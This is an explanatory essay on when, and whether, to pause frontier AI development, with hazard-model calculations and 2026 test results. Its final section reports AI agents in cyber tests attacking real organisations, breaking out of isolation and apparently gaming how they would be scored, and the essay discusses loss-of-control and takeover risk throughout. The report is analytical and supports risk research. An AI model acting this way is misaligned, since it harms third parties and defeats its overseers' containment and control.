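# When to pause AI development: why nobody can name the right time

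## What a pause is and what choosing its date requires

A pause in AI development is a temporary stop to some stated part of the work that produces the most capable AI models. Researchers call those models and the work on their successors the frontier. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, do most of that work. Supporters of a pause want time for safety research, security and law to catch up. Opponents say a pause would delay medical and economic benefits and that rivals might carry on regardless. Others prefer pacing, which means slowing frontier progress without stopping it. Many researchers, campaigners and company heads now say that frontier work should stop or slow at some point, but they disagree on when, partly because people use "pause" for measures with very different effects.

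### The terms of a pause

Anyone who proposes a pause has to fix what stops, who stops, how long the stop lasts and what ends it.

Proposals for a pause usually target training. To train a language model, a company runs a very large computation that adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts text well. The first and most expensive stage is pretraining. Engineers also do research, running smaller experiments to find better methods, and they increasingly use finished models to help. A company that stopped only its releases to customers could therefore still use an unreleased model to build the next one. In March 2026 U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a bill to halt the construction of new data centres until Congress enacts safeguards. It would limit the supply of computing power but leave companies free to train on the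 machines they already have.

A company's managers can decide to stop, and a country can stop its companies by law, but a stop by everyone needs an agreement. Several company heads have made their support depend on one, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who both did so without naming a date. Hassabis said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too. In February Amodei said much the same about slowing down, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*.

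When a pause ends matters as much as when it starts. A six-month pause that began in March 2023 would have ended that September. One that began the same day but lasted until the United States had a federal AI regulator with finished safety rules would still be in force in December 2026. Someone who thought March 2023 was a good time to start the six-month pause might well have thought it a terrible time to start the longer one.

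### Why "when?" has no answer on its own

Three measures from a single week show how much a pause's effect can differ from its stated length. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would begin pretraining its next flagship model at least six weeks late, in January instead of November. Smaller-scale research at the company continued, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026). He also proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which no company could use a much stronger new model to improve its successors, and he committed Anthropic to trying a 14-day version. The next day Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, published estimates of each measure's effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). The table gives the medians.

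| Measure | Projected delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining, research continues | 2 to 3 days, to the arrival of dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period from January 2027 | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; about 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |

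(Takeoff here is the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all cognitive work.)

So the six-week stop gains less time than the two-week one, probably because researchers keep improving their methods while the big training run is on hold, and the run then starts with those better methods. A waiting period recurs with each new model and slows the research itself.

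These figures come from a model with wide error bars, so the order of the three measures is probably more reliable than the numbers. Lifland thinks the figure for the pretraining delay is slightly too low. He calls his assumption for the longer waiting period generous because he applied it to every incremental improvement, whereas Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". Amodei says that continuing research will make up some of Anthropic's six weeks, but by no means all.

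Suppose someone wants to delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three months. When the pause should begin depends on what "pause" means. If it means the long waiting period, then by Lifland's median estimate it would have to start early, around January 2027, because the effect builds up with each new model. If it means a single six-week delay to one company's training run, no start date would give three months. If it means that every developer stops all training and research for three months, almost any start date before AI reached that ability would work, as long as nobody made up the lost time afterwards.

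### Calls for a pause, 2023 to 2026

The best-known early call for a pause asked for it to start immediately. On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that has gathered more than 31,000 signatures, urged all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. They did not want other AI development to stop. To justify the date, they cited OpenAI's statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems. They agreed, and wrote, "That point is now." They judged that models were becoming competitive with people at general tasks, and that not even the developers could reliably predict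 or control them.

By September 2025 the same institute no longer set a time limit. Its Statement on Superintelligence, a term for AI that surpasses human intelligence, called for a prohibition until there was both broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely and strong public support. Such a prohibition could last a year or forever, depending on what scientists find and what the public comes to think.

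In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development. They wanted the option to buy time but gave no date for using it. They wrote that the world lacked the tools and that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Jasjeet Sekhon, the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, added in a personal comment that the tools should exist "before we need them". Building the tools first and choosing the date later is sensible enough if the tools are ready in time.

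Amodei had signed that statement, and in September he went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies should take long enough to make their models safe and have outside evaluators confirm it. By pacing, he did not mean halting training. He hoped to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. The nearest he came to giving a date was his fear that within 6 to 12 months (between March and September 2027), a swarm of misbehaving AI agents might be able to take over the internet.

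Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill on 3 September and unveiled the legislation on the 23rd. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator was operating and had established rules and a process for reviewing models. Sanders called the pause "immediate", but it could begin only once the bill became law, and the bill faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The start and end of the pause therefore both depend on political events that nobody can date in advance.

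The two sponsors also want a permanent ban on superintelligence, which they define to include systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Some models of 2026 arguably come close to that already, and the ban would apply to any model that meets the definition, even after the pause ended.

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlined a law to slow it. His five principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on the use of AI to build better AI, and pacing the frontier generally. The speed limit includes a waiting period that would start whenever a company had a significantly stronger model, so its dates would depend on the technology. Other work would continue during this period,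 so "pacing" is a better word for it than "pause", though some press coverage called it a 60- to 90-day pause.

Hours later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limits would rise as safety methods improved, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each capability threshold, NDTV Profit reported in *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). As Diario TI pointed out in *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, Altman and Brockman did not say what the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that ignored it.

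On 1 December, Lifland proposed something much closer to the 2023 demand. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China. He would resume only if the talks failed, and then as slowly as the United States could without losing to China. A day later, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz was still asking what pacing the frontier means and which concrete steps it requires.

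### What an authoritative date would need

All these proposals face a trade-off between pausing too early and pausing too late. A pause that starts too early gives up the benefits AI would have brought in that time to reduce a small danger. It may also exhaust the public's patience and rivals' restraint before either is needed. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have been this kind of mistake, because safety researchers could have learned so little from the models of the day. A pause that starts too late stops the next model but can't undo an attack that the last one has carried out or recover a stolen copy of it.

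To say with authority where between these errors the right date lies, someone would need four things:

1. **The danger of present models.** How likely is it that the systems now in use, or in training, will cause a catastrophe in a given month?
2. **The pace of progress.** How soon will stronger systems arrive, and how much more dangerous will they be?
3. **Safety productivity.** How much does a month of safety research lower the danger from later systems?
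4. **An agreed way to weigh the costs.** How much delay to new medicines, say, is a given reduction in the chance of disaster worth, and who bears each?

Choosing a date for a pause requires reliable estimates of how dangerous models are and how fast AI will progress, and nobody has them. Lifland supports giving the government power to block training and release, but expects contested judgement calls every time, given the state of the science of risk assessment. *Pacing the Frontier* calls it hard to predict how much automated research would speed up progress. Matthew Rahtz of Google, who signed it, wrote that recent progress had shocked him after three years of evaluating what AI can do.

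People who otherwise want similar things disagree about safety productivity. Amodei believes that a well-used year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that getting the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, more than the US lead over China allows. Their targets differ slightly, but not enough to explain the gap between a year or two and many years. The disagreement affects the date, because a slowdown can begin fairly close to the dangerous threshold if a year or two of work is enough, but the time to start is now or already past if the work needs many years. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts his optimism on this point more than he argues for it, which seems fair, though Lifland's "many years" is also a judgement.

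Even perfect answers to the first three questions would not settle the fourth, which requires someone with the standing to decide for others. Each company knows the most about its own models but cannot see its rivals'. NDTV Profit reported that OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rival labs follow comparable standards. The companies also have a great deal of money at stake. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that Amodei's company was winning the race he proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public, which it did in November. David Sacks, a White House adviser, has attacked the plan as regulatory capture, in which rules are bent to suit the firms they govern, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which summarizes an Axios report.

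Elected governments have a better claim to weigh the trade-offs, at least for their own citizens. But the department that Sanders and Casar want does not exist, and neither does the "qualified agency" that Amodei would trust to lengthen the waiting period. Even if it existed, an American agency could not set the date for Chinese developers. That would require an international body, and President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that he wanted no part of international AI regulation (Scripps News, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026).

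## How the benefit of a pause depends on when it starts

If someone knew how dangerous AI models are, how fast they will improve and how much a month of safety research helps, they could calculate the safest date to start a pause. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, assumes values for all three and calculates that date. His "best" start is the one that leaves the lowest probability of catastrophe, because he doesn't try to settle how much delay a given gain in safety is worth.

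Gan's inputs are judgements rather than estimates. The main ones come from *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 post in which the AI Futures Project said it was highly uncertain and gave the numbers "for the sake of example". Gan picked most of the others himself as illustrations. His paper is a single-author working paper that has not been peer reviewed. He says that he used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the code and edit the draft, and that he checked all the output. Nobody else seems to have published a check of the paper, but its central formulas are short enough to work through by hand, and they give the figures he reports. The paper is therefore decent evidence about what follows from the AI Futures Project's guesses, but not about whether those guesses are right.

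Gan models only the takeoff period. His capability index, F, runs from 0 at the start of that period, when AI fully automates software engineering, to 1 at its end. On the AI Futures Project's numbers, a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% probability that humans irreversibly lose control of AI.

### From monthly hazard to probability

The hazard is the chance per month that this catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard over a period gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe during that period is

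P = 1 − e^(−H)

With a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year, H is 0.12 and P is about 11%. P is slightly below 12% because the catastrophe can happen only once, so each month's hazard applies only if the earlier months passed safely. The gap between H and P widens as H grows. When H is 1.386, P is 75%, and doubling H raises P only to 94%.

So Gan starts with a cumulative hazard of 1.386 and asks how much of it a pause would remove.

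### State hazard and step hazard

At any moment in Gan's model,

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

Here h(F) is the state hazard, the monthly danger of having a model of capability F in operation. A model that might act against its developers gets more chances the longer they run it. The next term is the step hazard, the danger of building a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It is the danger per unit of capability gained, k(F), multiplied by the speed at which capability is rising, dF/dt.

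The last factor is S, the protection from safety knowledge. Gan measures this knowledge by how much it reduces the hazard, so adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard. At the rate he assumes, a month of safety research adds 0.0861 to S, which cuts the hazard of every later model by 8.3%.

The distinction between state and step risks comes from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) illustrates state risk with asteroid strikes, whose risk accumulates the longer people remain exposed, and step risk with the creation of the first superintelligence, which brings a single spike of risk. Gan spreads the step hazard over the whole climb from 0 to 1 instead of concentrating it in one spike.

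During a pause dF/dt is zero, so the step hazard disappears, but the state hazard continues. Suppose a lab instead slowed down and took 36 months rather than 18 to cover the same range, spending twice as long at every level and learning nothing about safety. Its total step hazard would be unchanged, because it would take the same steps, but its total state hazard would double. Gan works out a less extreme case, in which a lab cuts capability research from 50% of its computing power to 7.7% and finishes a year late. If safety research achieved nothing, this slowdown would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

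Delay alone therefore doesn't make anyone safer, and in some models it raises the risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that speeding up technology across the board typically lowers the chance that a man-made catastrophe ever happens. Society spends less time at each dangerous level of technology, and it gets rich sooner, which makes it willing to give up more for safety. In slides from January 2025, they contrast this with the popular idea that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", which people often take as a reason to slow down. In the December 2025 version of the paper, they conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

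A reader of an earlier draft of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objected in an online discussion that if growth stopped for 1,000 years, the hazard should drop almost to zero and stay there, because nobody would be inventing anything dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner address part of this objection in their latest version, in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026). They accept that permanent stagnation can lower transition risk (their name for step hazard) by avoiding the dangerous experiments altogether. Merely changing the date of the experiments does not change that risk. They also accept that faster growth adds to it if the hazard rises more than in proportion to speed. But as long as there is any state risk, the safest growth rate in their model stays above zero.

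One might argue that a person can favour a pause without criticising that model, because a pause is different from slow growth.

That reply has some merit, because Trammell and Aschenbrenner's acceleration is "sector-neutral", meaning it speeds up protective technology along with everything else. Most people who want an AI pause would stop capability research and continue safety research, which is not neutral. In Gan's equations, safety knowledge grows with the time spent on research, whether or not capability advances. Much of the disagreement is about which model fits AI better. If protection comes mainly from progress itself, there is a good case for hurrying through the dangerous levels, but if it comes from months of research, a pause can help and its start date matters.

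### What a month's pause is worth

Suppose a lab pauses for a month and then resumes the same path one month late. The pause carries risk because the current model is still running. Since the lab is taking no steps, the hazard during the pause, w, is the state hazard after protection, h(F) × e^(−S).

The pause also has a benefit. The month produces an amount of safety knowledge, m, which reduces all later hazard by roughly the fraction m. If the cumulative hazard still ahead is A, the month saves about m × A. The net value of the month is therefore

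v = mA − w

At the start of the takeoff period, all of the hazard is still ahead, so A is 1.386. Gan's rate of learning makes m 0.0861, and the hazard of standing still is only 0.0024, because the first model in the period is not very dangerous. So

v = 0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.0024 ≈ 0.117

A one-month pause at that point would bring the probability of catastrophe down from 75% to about 72%.

A twelve-month pause reduces the hazard by less than twelve times as much as a one-month pause, because each month of research lowers a hazard that earlier research has already reduced. Gan's formula counts the twelve months as 7.48. Multiplying by 0.117 gives a reduction of 0.875, which leaves a cumulative hazard of 0.511 and a probability of 40%. Gan chose his rate of learning so that a year-long pause at the start would match the AI Futures Project's guess that its preferred regulation could reduce the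 risk from 75% to around 40%.

The value of a month of pause falls as the takeoff period goes on and turns negative at month 15.9. Most of the change comes from the hazard during a pause, which has risen roughly 35-fold by then, to about 0.08 a month. The hazard still ahead has fallen by only about a third, to 0.93. A late pause leaves people exposed to a very dangerous model while they study how to make its successor safer.

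The date when pausing stops being worthwhile depends somewhat on how the lab uses its computing power during the pause. If the lab moves it from capability research to safety research, it learns at 2.16 times the usual speed. A month of pause at the start then has a benefit of 0.255, and pausing is worthwhile until month 16.7. If the lab uses all its computing power to serve customers instead, it learns at half the usual speed, and pausing is worthwhile only until month 14.8.

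These late dates depend on the lab keeping its newest model in service. The AI Futures Project would prefer that a company that catches a model misbehaving take it out of use and wait for good safeguards. A pause that took the model out of use would have a much lower w and might still be worthwhile in month 17, though safety researchers would also lose the use of the model.

Gan also leaves out every danger except AI. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* points out that delaying AI exposes humanity for longer to natural disasters and other technologies, some of which a well-behaved superintelligence might prevent. This counts against a pause, but it changes little at the start of the takeoff period. Those other dangers would have to add about 11% a month to cancel a value of 0.117.

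### What a few months' error costs

In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months, for two reasons. He assumes that three quarters of the full-speed hazard comes in the upper half of the capability range, since a more capable model is better able to escape control. He also assumes that progress accelerates. The lab's computing power grows eightfold over the 18 months, which makes research about 2.8 times as fast, and the models become ten times as good at research. Together these make research 28 times as fast at the end as at the beginning. Capability doesn't reach the halfway mark until month 15.1, and the lab covers the other half in the remaining 2.9 months.

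The hazard at full speed rises from 0.0047 to 1.20 a month. If it stayed at 1.20 for a month, the probability of catastrophe in that month would be about 70%.

The table shows how this affects a 12-month pause in which the lab moves the computing it uses for capabilities into safety research. Gan reports the figures for month 0 and for no pause. The others come from putting different dates into his formulas.

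| Pause starts | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Month 0 | 15% |
| Month 6 | 19% |
| Month 9 | 23% |
| Month 12 | 31% |
| Month 15 | 50% |
| Month 16 | 63% |
| Month 17 | 81% |
| No pause | 75% |

A government that started three months late would lose less than two percentage points if it had aimed for month 0, but 19 if it had aimed for month 12. A pause that began in month 17 would be worse than no pause.

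Nobody will be able to tell from the date which month of Gan's scenario it is, either. Month 0 is the arrival of AI that fully automates software engineering, and AI Futures Project staff's median forecasts for its arrival range from 2027 to 2030. They also warn that by the time everyone agrees it has arrived, AI may have passed more dangerous milestones. In Gan's scenario, a government that spent a year deciding whether it had arrived would be at month 12, when each further month of argument greatly reduces the benefit of a pause.

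The length of the takeoff period is just as uncertain. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project's published forecasts have medians between 9 and 18 months, but their 90th percentiles range from 3.6 to 15.5 years. If the period were much longer than 18 months, the dangerous stretch would probably be longer too, and a three-month error would matter less.

### When waiting for stronger models pays

The calculation so far favours starting a pause at once because Gan's basic scenario includes no benefit from waiting. In that scenario, a month of safety research is as productive at the beginning as at the end, and everything learned about early models still applies to later ones. Neither assumption is obviously true, since stronger models could help with the research and a method for controlling one generation might fail on the next.

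Gan therefore assumes that the yield of safety research triples between the first model and the last, that half of the early knowledge loses its value along the way, or both. He finds the best time to start a 12-month pause in each case. Falls in probability are measured in percentage points from a baseline of 75%.

| Research yield by the end | Early knowledge kept | Best start, 18-month takeoff | Fall if the pause starts at month 0 | Fall at the best start | Best start, 36-month takeoff |
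|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | Month 0 | 60.2 | 60.2 | Month 0 |
| Tripled | All | Month 0 | 59.8 | 59.8 | Month 0 |
| Unchanged | Half | Month 2.1 | 44.4 | 44.4 | Month 21.3 |
| Tripled | Half | Month 9.2 | 44.8 | 47.9 | Month 26.1 |

Tripling the yield doesn't change the best start by itself, for two reasons. First, capability rises slowly at first. By month 9.2 the lab has covered only 18% of the range, so a month of research is only about 22% more productive than at month 0. Second, if all knowledge lasts, a year of research at month 0 already removes 89% of later hazard, which leaves little for better research to improve on. If half of the knowledge fades, the same year removes only about 67% of the hazard from the final models. There is then more to gain from learning later, when research is more productive and its results have less time to go out of date.

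Even in the case most favourable to waiting, starting the pause at month 9.2 instead of month 0 lowers the probability only from 30% to 27%. If a government waits until month 9.2 because it expects early knowledge to fade, but the knowledge lasts, the probability by Gan's formulas is about 24%, compared with 15% for an immediate pause. Waiting by mistake therefore adds about nine percentage points, compared with about three for starting immediately by mistake. On these numbers, someone who couldn't tell which case they were in should start early unless they were fairly confident that knowledge would fade and research would improve.

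With a 36-month takeoff period, waiting gains more (about six points in the most favourable case), and the best time to start a pause moves to month 26.1. But a government that planned to pause in month 26 would miss an 18-month takeoff period.

The AI Futures Project disagrees with Gan's basic scenario, even though he took his main numbers from its post. Its researchers care most about slowing down late in the takeoff period, when they think going too fast is most dangerous and time is "much more valuable" because smarter AIs can help with safety research and governing. Their guess of 40% was for a system of monthly risk limits, which would mostly slow the later stages. Gan applies it to a year-long pause at the very beginning, and acknowledges that this is a modelling assumption. I think it is the weakest part of the calculation.

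This matters because he derives his rate of learning from it. If the drop to 40% depended on having strong models to work with, researchers would learn less from a year of work on the first model than he assumes, and an early pause would be less useful.

Gan's basic scenario also favours an early start because it assumes that the speed of learning depends on the share of a lab's computing power that goes to safety, regardless of the amount. A lab with an eighth of the chips learns just as fast if it devotes the same share. In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan himself describes early safety spending as happening when computing power and model quality are low. He reports that a late delay is worthwhile if safety research becomes more productive with more computing power or more capable models, or if the danger continues after the takeoff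 period ends. His basic scenario assumes that the danger stops at that point, in the hope that a top-expert AI still under human control could help make its successors safe.

The overall level of danger doesn't affect the best date to start a pause. Many people think 75% is far too high. Gan cites a group of forecasters who put the probability of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10%. Scaling every hazard down by the same factor shrinks the advantages and disadvantages of each month equally, so the ranking of start dates stays the same. But it also shrinks the benefit of a pause, so two people could agree on the best month and still disagree about whether to pause at all. If the full-speed probability were 5%, a year-long pause at month 0 would reduce it to about 0.6%, a gain of 4.4 points, compared with 60 in the original scenario.

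Gan's model starts at month 0, so it doesn't cover a pause today. If its formula is extended to earlier dates, all of the hazard is still ahead and standing still is less hazardous. If researchers always learned the same amount per month, an earlier pause would therefore always be at least as good, and 1990 would have been at least as good a time to pause as 2026. But nobody in 1990 could have learned much about controlling the models of 2026, so a month of research must have been far less useful at some point in the past. Whether it is better to pause now or wait until month 0 depends on how much researchers can learn per month now compared with how much they could learn at month 0.

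The AI Futures Project's researchers are confident that aggressive pacing should begin at roughly month 0. They disagree about beginning today, partly because they expect month 0 at different times. Some think it would clearly be good, and others think it would be neutral or only slightly good. An early start would set a precedent and give officials practice. It might also use up some of the US lead over China, which they think allows about a year of delay. But they also say that slowing down while security improves could leave China with less to steal.

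## What has been measured about the danger of present models

Gan's hazard of 0.0024 a month for standing still is a guess about a future model that can fully automate software engineering. Nobody has measured this hazard for the models of 2026. Researchers have measured how well these models attack computer networks, how much they help people with dangerous biology, and how often they do harmful things without being asked. Some developers also publish ratings that sum up the risk in a word or two.

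### Attacks on computer networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what an attacker could do with frontier models. Its simpler tests are puzzles in which a model must find and exploit a weakness. No model could solve the expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of them, as AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

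A real attack chains dozens of steps, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. An AI agent (a model that can run commands and use software by itself) starts with some access to the network and tries to take it over. The first range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results in May 2026 for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In December, AISI reported on a much harder range called Zero Energy.

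| Range | Model | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 attempts |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 attempts |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | Never |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | Never |
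| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs |

A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts could plausibly have a long-run success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%, so the rise from 3 to 6 could be luck. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower, a range focused on the systems behind industrial equipment, is better evidence that it was the stronger attacker.

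Nobody defends either of these networks, and an agent is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks after somebody gave it access.

Zero Energy is a harder cyberattack test, which AISI spent five months building with the security company SpecterOps. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research, with encrypted or signed internal traffic, automated protection on its machines and a dedicated workstation for administrators. AISI planted no weakness in it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design without finding a complete route to the goal, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. AISI expected no public model to solve the test in 2026.

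GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved the Zero Energy cyber range the first time AISI used it, as AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). All 23 completed runs succeeded, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The attacks were also cheap. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. OpenAI released the two models about ten weeks apart.

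AISI calls these results "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The same models could probably do more with a larger budget, better software around the model or a human steering it. But the results don't set a minimum for the models' chance of success against a company with a competent security team, because several features of the test made the attack easier than a real one. AISI had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public versions. No security staff were watching the network. One of Windows' built-in protections for passwords was off because it worked badly in the simulation. A misconfigured router also let the agents reach the protected internal systems without first breaking into the network's outer machines, though they still had no login details.

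Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, reads the result similarly. He thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British organisations on their own, though he does not think the result proves that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. Diario TI reports that he expects open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, to reach the level of today's newest models during 2027. In July AISI had found that open-weight models trailed the frontier on its cyber tests by less than the 6 to 10 months it measured in 2025, though it did not assume that they would match the latest jump as quickly. If Haigh is right, the danger of AI break-ins will grow next year even if the frontier companies pause, unless the makers of open-weight models stop too.

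OpenAI reached a similar view of Astra from its own tests. The highest level of dangerous capability in the company's Preparedness Framework is Critical. On 7 August OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level in cybersecurity, and by 3 September it was sure that Astra had. OpenAI said in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many "well-protected systems" and devise attacks on them without human direction.

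OpenAI released the model the same day, after strengthening its protections against misuse. The company had said in *Path to Astra* that only a group of testers would get the most advanced cyber functions at first. The Critical label therefore describes what the model could do with its protections removed. The monthly danger also depends on how well those protections hold and who gets around them.

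An outside test suggests that "well-protected" has limits. The security company Irregular had Astra look for ways into real software and hardware products, with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives success rates of 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge at the top level, Elite. Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to what is difficult for an AI.

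### Help with biological and chemical weapons

Anthropic uses two thresholds for these weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could stand in for the rare experts whose scarcity holds back the development of new ones. In September the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and said in the model's *System Card* (2026) that it held this view with some uncertainty. It placed Claude Opus 5.5 on the same side of both lines, and in November it decided that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model, had not reached CB-2 either. (Anthropic sells each model in the Mythos line under two names. Fable is the public version, with strong safeguards, and Mythos is the version for vetted organisations.)

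*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by Mowshowitz, quotes the results of an exercise in which teams used Mythos 5.2 on research problems. In one scenario, on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5, which came out seven weeks earlier.

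Both figures are opinions about what would have happened without the model, and people may be bad at judging that. The graders have so far given no plan more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model often overestimated how new its ideas were. A tool that speeds up reading and analysis but has poor judgement about what will work does not replace a rare expert, so Anthropic's decision on CB-2 looks reasonable. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but complains that the company has not made clear what result would have crossed the threshold, and he doubts that this method will detect when a model crosses it.

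*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory biology that has both peaceful and dangerous uses. The trial randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without access to mid-2025 models. On the main measure, 4 of the 77 people with access succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

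Those models did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, since 73 of the 77 who had them still failed. The trial provides much weaker evidence about a moderate effect, because only nine people succeeded across both groups. The 95% interval for the difference in success rates runs from about 9 percentage points lower with models to about 6 points higher. An increase of 6 points would nearly double a novice's chance of success. Even a modest improvement could matter if many people tried, because a catastrophe might need only one of them to succeed.

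We can also infer little from this result about Mythos 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which are more than a year newer, but it is a reason to be careful with their test scores. Hong and colleagues point out that frontier models were already beating experts on written tests of laboratory protocols and troubleshooting, yet the people who used them did no better at the lab work itself. Newer models may help more with the practical work, or the bottleneck may be manual skill, which no chatbot supplies. Finding out would take another trial, and nobody seems to have published one with a 2026 model.

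The trial also does not contradict Anthropic's finding that its models have reached CB-1, because that threshold concerns people with some technical background, who start with skills the novices lacked.

### Harm that nobody asked for

A model could also cause harm without any human intending it, and in 2026 several did so during tests. In August, AISI reported that AI agents had taken unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber test. The agents ran on Anthropic and OpenAI models and attacked "real people and organizations", according to *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026). AISI had given them internet access to match the tools of a real attacker (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

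AISI describes its incident as one of several across the sector. The largest happened in July, when OpenAI agents in another cyber test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April.

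These agents were all working on cyber tasks, so they already had instructions to attack something. The incidents are therefore weak evidence about what a model will do while it answers a customer's emails. They are fairly strong evidence that capable agents sometimes go far outside their task, and that two leading companies and a government institute all failed to contain them. An agent can go outside its task without having a sinister goal, since trying too hard to complete a test was apparently enough.

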